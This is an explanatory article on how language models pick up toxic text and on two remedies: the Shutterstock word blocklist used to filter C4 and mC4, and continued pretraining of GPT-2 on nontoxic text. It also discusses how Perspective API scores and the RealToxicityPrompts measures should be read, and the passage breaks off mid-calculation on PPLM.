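# Removing Toxic Text from Training Data: Word Blocklists and Continued Pretraining on Nontoxic Text

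## How language models pick up toxic text and how toxicity is scored

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text and writes by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. For most models since OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), this text has come mainly from the public web. The web contains insults, slurs and threats, and models trained on it sometimes produce them too. Researchers call such output toxic.

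Two of the earliest remedies for toxicity in language models change the training text. Developers who use a word blocklist delete every document that contains any word on the list. Google researchers did this when they built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. In continued pretraining on nontoxic text, developers leave the original corpus unchanged and train a finished model further on documents that a classifier has scored as harmless. Judging either remedy requires understanding how a model picks up toxic text and measuring how much it generates.

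### Next-token training

Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model receives the tokens so far and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding tokens in the corpus.

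Suppose that a swear word follows the phrase "she is full of" one time in twenty in the training text. A model that gives swearing a 5% chance there gets a smaller penalty than a model that gives it 1%, and a model that gives it no chance gets an infinite penalty. The formula treats toxic text like any other text. The trained model uses the same probabilities when it writes, so about one in twenty of its continuations will contain a swear word. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found that innocuous openings ending in "full of" were among those that led every model they tested to produce toxic text.

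Researchers usually check a model's general quality with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log p over a text. It measures how badly the model predicts the text, so higher is worse. GPT-2's perplexity of about 18 on held-out web text means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Papers on detoxification use perplexity in two ways. Gehman and colleagues measured how well the detoxified model predicts text written by people. *DeStein* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) measured fluency by using a somewhat larger model to score text that the detoxified model wrote. Perplexities from the two procedures are not comparable.

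### Where one can intervene

To reduce toxicity, developers can change the corpus before training, train the finished model further, or adjust the output as the model writes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) sorts the literature along these lines. The papers it cites usually refer to continued pretraining as domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT).

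Deleting documents before training is the most thorough of these methods, because a document the model never saw cannot affect its probabilities. It is also the hardest to reverse, because changing the filter means training again from the start. Continued pretraining takes far less compute (Gehman and colleagues used about 150,000 documents), but it starts from parameters that toxic text has already shaped. They asked whether a model can ever fully forget such text.

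Methods that act during generation leave the training data unchanged. Some set the probability of banned words to zero, some sample several continuations and keep the one a classifier rates least toxic, and some, such as DeStein, shift the model's internal activations. A word blocklist can be used during generation to block individual words, or on the training corpus, where it removes the whole document containing a listed word, regardless of what else the document is about.

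### What a Perspective score means

Nearly all the toxicity measurements in this field come from Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered for free since 2017. A user sends it a text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave ...". The classifier used for the 2020 results was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

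Jigsaw intends the score as a probability. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind study, that a text scoring 0.7 is not necessarily more severely toxic than one scoring 0.5. The classifier is only more certain that it is toxic. A mildly rude remark full of swear words can score higher than a politely worded threat.

A Perspective score can overstate the probability that people will call a text toxic. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had five trained annotators judge 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. Perspective ranked the tweets well. Given one toxic and one nontoxic tweet, it scored the toxic one higher about 90% of the time. But a tweet that scored about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 chance of being called toxic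 by the majority of annotators.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a critical survey of 241 papers that use or study the tool, points to a likely reason. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half nontoxic, unlike any real corpus. If 0.7 is the correct probability of toxicity for an even split, then in a corpus where 2% of documents are toxic, the odds become (0.7/0.3) × (0.02/0.98), or about 1 to 21, which is a probability under 5%. The actual correction depends on how closely a corpus resembles Jigsaw's reference set, which nobody outside Jigsaw can determine.

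*RealToxicityPrompts* reports that Perspective's scores for 100 web documents correlated with the judgements of three of its authors at r = 0.83. On 100 passages written by GPT-2, the correlation fell to 0.65. The shared variance is therefore roughly 69% for the web documents and 42% for the model's output. Perspective is thus noisier on machine-written text, and any claim to have detoxified a model has to be tested on that kind of text.

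Welbl and colleagues give some reasons for caution about scoring such text with Perspective. Jigsaw built Perspective for forum comments. The usual test scores continuations of 20 tokens, which are often too short to judge, and cutting the text off after the last token can shorten a harmless word to "ass" and trigger the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues report, from an earlier study, that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from Jigsaw's published documentation. Where that limit applied, the score for a long document submitted whole reflects only those first 501 characters.

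Researchers have used Perspective both to pick the nontoxic documents for further training and to grade the result, so an error in the classifier can affect the choice of documents and go unnoticed in the evaluation. The best-known error is that toxicity classifiers give too high a score to text that is written in a minority dialect or contains identity mentions, which are words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a social group. The dialect studied most is African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Researchers compare it with White-aligned English (WAE), their label for English statistically associated with white authors in the United States.

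### How much of the training text is toxic

The counts are still useful for comparing corpora. OpenAI assembled GPT-2's corpus from about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to, and other researchers later built an open replica called OpenWebText. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus score 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% in OpenWebText. Welbl and colleagues reported a share of 0.6% for C4.

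GPT-2's corpus was twice as toxic as its replica, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), while the replica's builders had only required that a post reach a minimum popularity. Gehman and colleagues do not isolate the cause, and the two collections cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents. But a subreddit blocklist filters links by where they were posted, without checking the text of the linked pages. At least 63,000 documents in GPT-2's corpus had also appeared on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined.

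C4's toxic share is low because its filter checked the words on each page, but the corpus is so large that it still contains a lot of toxic text. Welbl and colleagues' counts imply that C4 has about 366 million documents, and 0.6% of that is about 2.2 million, several times the number of toxic documents in GPT-2's corpus.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

To measure how toxic models' text is, Gehman and colleagues built a test from sentences in OpenWebText. They scored the sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt and had each model continue it 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time. Scored on their own, 21,744 of the prompts counted as toxic and 77,272 as nontoxic.

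Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more, so at least 27,000 of the nontoxic prompts, over a third, are the first halves of sentences that scored as toxic when whole. The test is designed to elicit toxic text, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a model produces it in ordinary use.

Two measures summarise the 25 continuations:

- Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maxima over all prompts. For GPT-2 it was 0.51 on nontoxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones.
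- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2 it was 0.48 on nontoxic prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones.

Both describe the worst of 25 tries, and readers often take the toxicity probability for something it is not. It does not mean that 48% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic. If each continuation is toxic with chance p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 25 is

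1 − (1 − p)^25.

Setting this to 0.48 gives (1 − p)^25 = 0.52 and p ≈ 0.026. So about one continuation in 39 was toxic, assuming all prompts are equally likely to produce toxic text.

Because the rate varies between prompts, 2.6% is a lower bound on the average rate. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^25 flattens as p rises, so a very risky prompt adds much to the average rate but little to the toxicity probability, which counts a prompt only once however many of its continuations are toxic. For example, if half of the prompts had a rate of 0.5% and the other half 7.1%, the toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but the average rate would be 3.8%.

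The flattening also distorts comparisons between methods. Halving p from 2.6% to 1.3% lowers the toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.28. On toxic prompts, where a toxicity probability of 0.88 corresponds to a p of about 8.1%, halving p lowers it only to 0.65. The toxicity probability also depends on the number of continuations, and with five instead of 25, a p of 2.6% gives 0.12.

The formula helps assess how far toxicity in a corpus carries over into the output. In the table, the results for GPT-1 and GPT-2 come from Gehman and colleagues, those for the C4 model come from Welbl and colleagues, and the last column is calculated with the formula.

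| Model and corpus | Share of corpus scoring 0.5 or more | Toxicity probability, nontoxic prompts | Implied p (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, books | 9.1% (of sampled sentences) | 0.60 | 3.6% |
| GPT-2, pages linked from Reddit | 4.3% (of documents) | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| 1.4-billion-parameter model, C4 | 0.6% (of documents) | 0.44 | 2.3% |

The order is what we would expect if models pick up toxicity from their training text, but the differences are not proportional. The toxic share of C4 is a seventh of that in GPT-2's corpus, while the implied rate is only about a tenth lower. The models also differ in size and design, so the table can only suggest a pattern. Welbl and colleagues' own experiment provides firmer evidence. They trained the same model on C4 and on more strictly filtered versions of it, and stricter filtering tended to give lower toxicity scores.

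Prompting partly explains the weak carry-over, because a prompt that leans towards an insult can bring out any toxic language the model has retained. Without a prompt, the C4 model's toxicity probability was 0.16 and GPT-2's was 0.33, a much wider gap than with prompts.

### Scores from different years

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it, and gave users no way to call an older version. To measure the effect, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts, which dated from 2020, in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% by these counts, though they report 49%. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

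Many of the changes were corrections. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 in the older version to 0.01 in the newer one, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The 2020 figures therefore count a good deal of nontoxic text as toxic. Scores for some compound swear words rose.

The scores shifted unevenly, which changed how models compared with one another. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that had tested 37 models, kept the scores from the day each model was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, 13 models' values for the main toxicity measure changed and 24 places in the ranking moved, with one OpenAI model going from 35th to 23rd. Continued pretraining on nontoxic text came out less toxic relative to other detoxification methods than when its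 results were first published. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method only months old, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% on identical text, but its standing against the other methods worsened.

A new paper that copies an older method's score and compares it with its own new score may therefore be using results from two versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues advise rescoring all outputs together. Li and colleagues did rescore their prompts, and for GPT-2 large without detoxification they report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.557 and a toxicity probability of 0.567. Those numbers aren't comparable with the 2020 figures for the smaller GPT-2, because the model, the selection of prompts and the version of the classifier all differ. Comparisons are most reliable within a single paper that scored all outputs at the same time.

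Even rescoring text with Perspective will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw offers no help in moving to another tool, and it stopped taking requests for larger quotas in February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive is a fixed reference for those texts, but it cannot score text from new models.

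## The word list that shaped C4, 2012 to 2020

The word list that Google applied to C4 began as a filter for Shutterstock, a stock-photo website. Shutterstock's engineers kept a list of terms that the site's search autocomplete and recommendation engine should not suggest. They put it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 9 March 2012, according to its record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software (*List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*). In Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which introduces the list, the engineers acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and say they decide by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The answer varies with culture, language and place, so they call their choices a best guess and invite anyone to add words.

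That question suits search suggestions, where blocking a harmless term matters little because the customer can still type it in full. It probably also explains the list's contents. A photo library has good reason not to suggest "nipple" to someone who has typed "ni", although the word is neither rude nor hostile, but little reason to list insults that nobody would type into an image search.

Shutterstock's licence lets anyone reuse the list with credit, and programmers have used it to keep obscenities out of online polls and to flag them in place names on OpenStreetMap. C4 used the same list to filter web pages for training language models, so a mistaken match removed a whole page.

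### What is on the list

Sightengine, which sells moderation software, puts the English list at 403 entries in its *Content Moderation / Knowledge Center / Guide*. It describes them as mainly sexual, with almost no words related to hate speech.

The GitHub file *swearWords.json*, apparently an earlier copy of the list, supports this. It does not credit Shutterstock, but its roughly 340 entries include "barely legal", the entry that Sightengine quotes, and all four that *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) quotes from the list. C4 used a longer version, so the counts that follow are approximate.

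Roughly four in five entries in the file concern sex: acts, fetishes, kinds of pornography, titles of notorious videos and parts of the body. Many of these words, such as "penis", "rectum", "semen", "rape" and "incest", also have medical or legal uses. General swear words make up a much smaller group. About two dozen entries, or 7%, counting variant spellings separately, are slurs or dated names for ethnic groups and for gay or transgender people. "Neonazi", "swastika" and "white power" are nearly the only entries on extremism. Everyday insults such as "idiot" and "moron" are missing.

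The file does not contain "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender". Its LGBTQ-related entries are sexual terms ("gay sex", "homoerotic", "bi curious"), slang such as "twink" (a slim young gay man), the name of a genre of Japanese comics about male couples ("yaoi"), and about nine slurs. But the plain word "sex" probably affects more writing about gay people than any other entry. The matching code ignores capitalization and matches an entry wherever it has a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the text on each side. It therefore skips "Sussex" but matches "sex" in "same-sex marriage", because a hyphen counts as punctuation.

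### The list among C4's filters

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built C4 to train T5. T5 is a family of models that handle translation, summarisation, question answering and classification all by turning input text into output text. They started from the text that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had extracted from pages in April 2019. Most of that text was menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish rather than natural language. The table lists their filters in the order they describe them, with the English check last, as in the code that builds the corpus.

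| Condition | What the filter deletes |
|---|---|
| A line does not end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | The line |
| A page has fewer than five sentences, or a line has fewer than three words | The page, or the line |
| A page contains any entry on the word list | The page |
| A line contains the word "Javascript" | The line |
| A page contains the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum" | The page |
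| A page contains a curly bracket, a sign of program code | The page |
| The same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus | All copies but one |
| A language detector gives a page less than a 99% chance of being English | The page |

A single match with the word list deleted the whole page, regardless of the page's length or the word's meaning in context. If the filter for unfinished lines ran first, a listed word in a menu or heading did not cause the page to be deleted, because that filter had already removed the line.

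Raffel and colleagues grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as content "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider". They did not present the list as a way to make T5 less toxic. It was one of several simple tests for junk, and they also removed any page that contained placeholder text or a curly bracket. For "Javascript", however, they deleted only the line, since the word usually came from a notice asking the visitor to switch Javascript on and the rest of the page could still be good text. They could also have deleted only the lines that contained listed words.

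Raffel and colleagues did not test the list's effect separately. They compared C4 with a version cleaned only with the language check, so a difference between the two could come from any of the other steps. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues released a version of C4 that skipped only the word-list filter.

### How much the list removed

Dodge and colleagues released three versions of the corpus and counted the text from each web address as one document. The last column shows the average number of tokens per document.

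| Version | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages without further filtering | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,300 |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| C4, with the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |

C4 contains 365,233,500 documents, according to the counts in TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets. The builders held back about one in a thousand of these for validation.

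The list removed 30 million of the 395 million documents that had passed every other filter, or about 8%. Those documents held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, or about 21%. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average of the documents that stayed.

The other filters removed far more text than the list did, cutting the corpus from 1.4 trillion tokens to 198 billion, a loss of 86%. Many of the pages they removed must also have contained listed words, so the 30 million counts only documents that the list removed and the other filters would have kept. But those documents had already passed the tests for natural English, which makes them more valuable as training text than the average page the other filters removed.

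### Why long documents suffer more

A longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose that each token has a chance r of being one, independently of the others. A document of n tokens escapes only if all n tokens do, so the chance that the filter deletes it is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If listed words appear once per 10,000 tokens, the filter deletes about 4% of documents with 430 tokens, 13% of those with 1,400, and 63% of those with 10,000, the length of a long court judgment or a few chapters of a novel. The filter deletes longer documents more often even though they use listed words at the same rate as shorter ones.

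This effect could explain the whole difference in length between the documents that C4 lost and those it kept. When listed words are rare, a document's chance of removal is roughly proportional to its length, and the removed documents have an average length of

m(1 + c²),

where m is the average length of all documents and c is the standard deviation of their lengths divided by m. With m at about 500, an average of 1,400 requires c to be about 1.3, or a standard deviation of some 670 tokens. That is plausible for web pages, which range from a few lines to whole books. So the 1,400-token average is no evidence that the list picked out some especially long kind of writing, such as erotic fiction, though the totals don't rule that out either.

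Real text departs from the formula because listed words cluster. A pornographic page may contain dozens, while most pages contain none. This clustering helps the filter, since a page with dozens of matches is usually one its users meant to delete. The formula applies best to pages where a listed word is incidental. In a long forum thread, for example, one commenter's swearing makes the filter delete everything the others wrote.

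Deleting only the sentences that contained a listed word, instead of the whole page, would have removed much less text. At one listed word per 10,000 tokens, about 0.2% of 20-token sentences contain one, compared with 13% of 1,400-token documents. The argument for deleting the page is that a listed word is evidence about the text around it. On a pornographic page, many of the sentences without a listed word are still part of the pornography. This reasoning fails for a page of medical advice, where a listed word doesn't indicate that the surrounding text is pornographic.

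### Harmless pages deleted and hostile pages kept

The filter deletes harmless pages that contain a listed word, such as a health page with the sentence "The disease affects either sex equally." It also keeps hostile pages that contain no listed words, such as one with the sentence "Your kind ruins every town it moves into, and nobody would miss you."

The second mistake is common in C4. Roughly 2.2 million of its documents count as toxic by Welbl and colleagues' figures, and all of them had passed the word list. Some will be false alarms by Perspective, but there is no reason to think all of them are. Dodge and colleagues point out that text can be hateful through innuendo and slights, without any offensive word, and that how offensive a listed word is depends on who uses it and to whom.

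Editing the list to reduce one of these mistakes tends to increase the other. Adding "kind" or "ruins" would catch the hostile sentence above but also delete a vast number of harmless pages. Dropping "sex" would save the health page but let in pornography that uses no other listed word. Better entries can improve the balance, but no list can eliminate both mistakes, because the filter doesn't account for how a page uses a word.

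A hostile page that the filter misses adds a little to the toxic text already in C4, but the filter deletes every page on which it finds even one listed word. No page that uses "sex" as a separate word in an ordinary sentence should therefore remain, whether it concerns pornography, contraception or discrimination law. A model trained only on C4 has almost no examples from which to learn how people use the word.

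### Why engineers used it

Despite these faults, the list had advantages for engineers in 2019. Searching a page for 400 strings takes an ordinary processor a fraction of a second and needs no labelled examples or trained classifier. That matters at the scale of 1.1 billion pages. Dodge and colleagues estimated that running C4's scripts cost thousands of dollars even with filters this simple.

The word list was also transparent and reproducible. Anyone who wants to know why the filter deleted a page can find the entry that matched, whereas a classifier such as Perspective returns only a score. The code that builds C4 downloads one fixed version of the list, so rerunning it on the same crawl produces the same decisions even if the list has since been edited on GitHub. Perspective's scores, by contrast, changed over the years.

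T5's designers could have used the 42 billion tokens missing from C4. They trained T5 on about 1 trillion tokens, several times the size of C4, so the models went through the same text repeatedly. English web text was plentiful, and a builder with hundreds of billions of tokens may accept losing good pages to remove bad ones, but the repetition in T5's training weakens that argument.

The argument that enough text remains also depends on the lost pages resembling the ones that stay. If the filter had deleted 8% of documents at random, the rest would have kept the same mix of subjects and writers. But it deleted pages based on their vocabulary, and Dodge and colleagues found that it was most likely to remove text in some minority dialects and pages that mention sexual orientation.

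These advantages hold whether or not the list makes a model less toxic, which T5's designers were not trying to do. Other researchers later measured the list's effect on toxicity, and some also used it to block words while a model generates text.

### The lists for other languages

A year after C4, Google researchers extended its method beyond English. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) describe mC4, a corpus in 101 languages that they built for a multilingual version of T5. Some of these languages are rare on the web, so the researchers used all 71 monthly crawls that Common Crawl had released, whereas C4 used only one.

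"mT5: A Massively Multilingual Pre-trained Text-to-Text Transformer" adapted several of C4's filters. Many languages do not end sentences with English punctuation, so it replaced the punctuation test with a requirement that a page have at least three lines of 200 or more characters. It also lowered the confidence required of the language detector from 99% to 70%. It still deleted pages with bad words, using lists from the same GitHub repository.

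The repository had no list for most of the languages in mC4. Shutterstock's page names 28 lists, including two for French and one for Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*. These lists cover 27 languages, so at least 74 of mC4's 101 languages had none. How strictly a language was filtered therefore depended on whether someone had contributed a list for it and how many words that person had listed.

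Such lists remain uneven across languages even after years of collecting. A successor project, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, describes Shutterstock's original as no longer maintained and merges many similar lists into one collection for 75 languages. It has almost 13,000 entries for English, but 433 for Hungarian and 71 for Amharic. Most of the English entries are there because people keep inventing spellings to get past filters. The compiler asks native speakers to review the lists. The collection also keeps 51 doubtful words in their own file, under headings such as medical terms, religion and sexual orientation, so that users can decide about them separately.

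The lists for other languages also contained words that were too common. *UniMax* (2023) reports that when Google researchers updated mC4 for a new set of models, they dropped every term that on its own had removed more than 10% of the documents in a language. By the formula above, a word that makes up about one token in 4,100 would remove 10% of documents that are 430 tokens long. A word this common is unlikely to be obscene in most of its uses.

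They also let through a random 0.1% of the documents with listed words. They wanted models to have some exposure to every term, which they expected to help with tasks such as detecting toxic text. The same allowance would have restored about 30,000 of the 30 million documents that the list removed from C4. The updated corpus has 9.0 billion documents, 35% more than mC4, but it also includes newer crawls up to August 2022, so the increase does not measure how much text the stricter filter had removed.

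## Continued pretraining on nontoxic text, 2020

Filtering the training corpus doesn't help someone who already has a trained model. Few research groups in 2020 could afford to train a language model from scratch, but OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameters, and a single good graphics card was enough to train its smallest version a little further. Continued pretraining on nontoxic text was a new use of a technique that researchers had developed to make models better at handling scientific papers and product reviews.

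### A second phase of pretraining

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model already trained on a broad mix of text would gain from more training on one kind of text. They used RoBERTa, which had been trained on 160 GB of English. RoBERTa predicts words hidden at random in a passage, whereas GPT-2 predicts the next token, but training lowers the average of −log p for the correct token in both cases. The researchers continued RoBERTa's training separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, using between 2 and 8 billion tokens of each. They called this domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT).

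After the biomedical training, the average of −log p on unseen biomedical papers fell from 1.32 to 0.99, which means the typical probability RoBERTa gave to the correct token rose from about 27% to 37%. On text like RoBERTa's original corpus, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.63, and the typical probability fell from about 30% to 20%. The other three adapted models also got worse at predicting general text.

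This loss was a side effect for Gururangan and colleagues, who wanted better classifiers and got them. On one task, sorting citations in research papers by their purpose, the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4. Detoxification aims for such a loss. If training on biomedical papers makes a model worse at predicting other text, training on nontoxic text might make it worse at predicting insults. Two of the researchers, Suchin Gururangan and Noah Smith, also worked on *RealToxicityPrompts*, which applied DAPT to GPT-2 with nontoxic text as the domain.

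The analogy is imperfect because biomedical papers have their own vocabulary, whereas about 96% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus already counted as nontoxic. A second phase of training on nontoxic web text therefore gives the model little new material and mainly changes the proportions of toxic and nontoxic text it has been trained on. Gururangan and colleagues' result for news suggests that such a phase may do little. RoBERTa's original corpus included news, and further training on news slightly worsened its predictions of news, raising the loss from 1.08 to 1.16.

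### Choosing the documents

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score the documents in OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's corpus, for toxicity. They kept the least toxic 2%, excluding any document that had supplied a test prompt. This gave them 151,915 documents for training and 1,535 for checking progress. The highest score among them was 0.032 and the average was 0.021.

This cut-off is much stricter than the word "nontoxic" suggests. About 98% of OpenWebText scores below 0.5, the usual threshold for toxicity, but Gehman and colleagues used only the lowest-scoring 2% of the corpus. A document with a score of 0.1 did not qualify, although Perspective rated it as very probably harmless. Reports of violent crime, for instance, probably score higher than recipes, so the second phase may have changed what GPT-2 wrote about as well as how politely it wrote. Perspective's inflated scores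 for minority dialects probably also excluded much writing in those dialects, and researchers measured the consequences in 2021.

They then trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on these documents for three epochs, or passes through the text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) selected documents in the same way for *DExperts* and counted 63 million tokens, so three passes come to about 190 million. GPT-2's original corpus was 40 GB, or roughly 10 billion tokens at four characters per token. The second phase therefore used about 2% as many tokens as a single pass through the original corpus.

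### Why leaving out toxic text lowers its probability

Continued pretraining uses the same objective as the original pretraining, with no penalty for toxic text. Toxic words become less likely only because the nontoxic training text has other words where they might have appeared.

At each position in the training text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step then pushes the score of each token v in proportion to

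y(v) − p(v),

where p(v) is the probability the model gave to v, and y(v) is 1 if v is the token that came next and 0 if it is not. Suppose that the text reads "she is full of energy", and that the model gave "energy" a 2% chance and a swear word a 5% chance. The push on "energy" is +0.98 and the push on the swear word is −0.05. A harmless alternative such as "hope" also gets a negative push, in proportion to its own probability. But "hope" will follow "full of" in some other document and recover, whereas the swear word almost never will.

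This formula may also explain why some toxicity remains. The push on an absent word shrinks with its probability, so a word at 0.5% gets a tenth of the push it got at 5%. Its probability keeps falling but never reaches zero. The push also applies only in contexts that occur in the new text. Hardly any documents scoring below 0.032 contain a sentence that opens with a string of slurs, or one like it, so any change in how the model continues such a sentence has to come indirectly, through parameters it also uses for other text.

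### How much toxicity fell

The table gives Gehman and colleagues' full results. "Max." is the expected maximum toxicity and "Prob." is the toxicity probability. Every row uses 25 continuations per prompt except PPLM, which uses 10.

| Method | Max., no prompt | Max., toxic prompts | Max., nontoxic prompts | Prob., no prompt | Prob., toxic prompts | Prob., nontoxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
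| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Further training on nontoxic text | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| "Nontoxic" control token | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Reweighted vocabulary | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Ban on listed words | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
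| PPLM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Further training on nontoxic text lowered the toxicity probability from 0.33 to 0.09 without a prompt, from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic prompts, and from 0.48 to 0.23 on nontoxic ones. If continuations are independent and all prompts carry the same risk, the share of toxic continuations on nontoxic prompts fell from about 2.6% to 1.0%.

If the second phase left some prompts as likely to produce toxic text as before, the average rate fell less than that. For example, if a fifth of the prompts had a rate of 10% after training and the rest had a rate of 0.23%, the toxicity probability would still be 0.23, but the average rate would be about 2.2%. Gehman and colleagues did find 327 prompts that led all their models, including the detoxified ones, to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more.

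On toxic prompts, the same conversion gives a fall from 8.1% to 3.5%. This 57% reduction is close to the 60% reduction on nontoxic prompts, although the method looks much weaker on toxic prompts when measured by toxicity probability. Without a prompt, the rate fell by about three quarters, from 1.6% to 0.4%. The assumption of equal risk is safe for unprompted texts because they all start from the same point.

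The method probably works best without a prompt because the model then writes its own opening, which after the second phase usually resembles that of a nontoxic document. A prompt puts the model in a context that its new training text may never have covered. Results from the model trained on toxic text fit this explanation, since nontoxic prompts lowered its toxicity probability to 0.77, from 0.93 without a prompt.

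*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) repeated the experiment and also found that training on the least toxic text lowered toxicity. The best model trained this way cut the probability of toxic text by 27% on the hardest prompts.

### Toxic text, control tokens and banned words

For comparison, Gehman and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2 on the most toxic 2% of OpenWebText, which averaged 0.591 on Perspective. They used the same amount of text and the same settings as for the nontoxic copy. Without a prompt, the implied rate rose from 1.6% to about 10%. Extra training alone would have moved both copies in the same direction, so the difference between them came from the kind of text.

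For the control-token method, the researchers drew a random sample of documents from OpenWebText, marked each one at the start as "toxic" or "nontoxic", and trained GPT-2 further on the result. They then started each generation with the nontoxic marker. The toxicity probability fell only to 0.26 without a prompt, 0.84 on toxic prompts and 0.44 on nontoxic ones. With a threshold of 0.5, about 98% of the documents would have carried the nontoxic marker, so the marker does little to narrow down what text follows. Even the small improvement may come from the sample rather than the marker, because the share of toxic documents in OpenWebText is half that in GPT-2's own corpus. A run on the same sample without markers would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports none.

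The other methods in the table act during generation and don't change the model's parameters. Gehman and colleagues reweighted the vocabulary by learning how strongly each token is associated with toxic and nontoxic documents, then raising the scores of nontoxic tokens. Reweighting did better than the control token on prompted text but worse without a prompt.

The word ban used the same list that Google applied to C4, but applied it to GPT-2's output instead of the training corpus. While GPT-2 generated text, the software gave zero probability to any token that would complete a listed word. The toxicity probability fell to 0.27 without a prompt, 0.81 on toxic prompts and 0.43 on nontoxic prompts. The figure for nontoxic prompts implies a rate of 2.2%, down from 2.6%.

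A ban like this has little effect on the meaning of what a model is about to write. When it blocks one word, the probabilities of all the others rise in proportion, including those of insults such as "idiot" that seem to be missing from the list. Disguised spellings also get past the ban. In one of Gehman and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 wrote a common insult with dollar signs in place of two letters.

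This weak result does not apply to C4, where filtering with the list also removed all the text around a listed word, including insults that were not on the list. Testing the list as a corpus filter requires training models on filtered and unfiltered text.

### PPLM's apparent lead

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which Dathathri and colleagues published in 2020, has the lowest toxicity in the table. It uses a classifier that scores toxicity from the model's internal activations. As the model generates text, PPLM calculates how to change those activations to lower the score, and shifts them in that direction. Generating a continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues sampled PPLM only 10 times per prompt, on 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000.

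Taking the worst of 10 tries instead of 25 flatters PPLM. If all prompts carried the same risk, its 0.17 on nontoxic prompts would become

1 − (1 − 0.17)^2.5 ≈ 0.37

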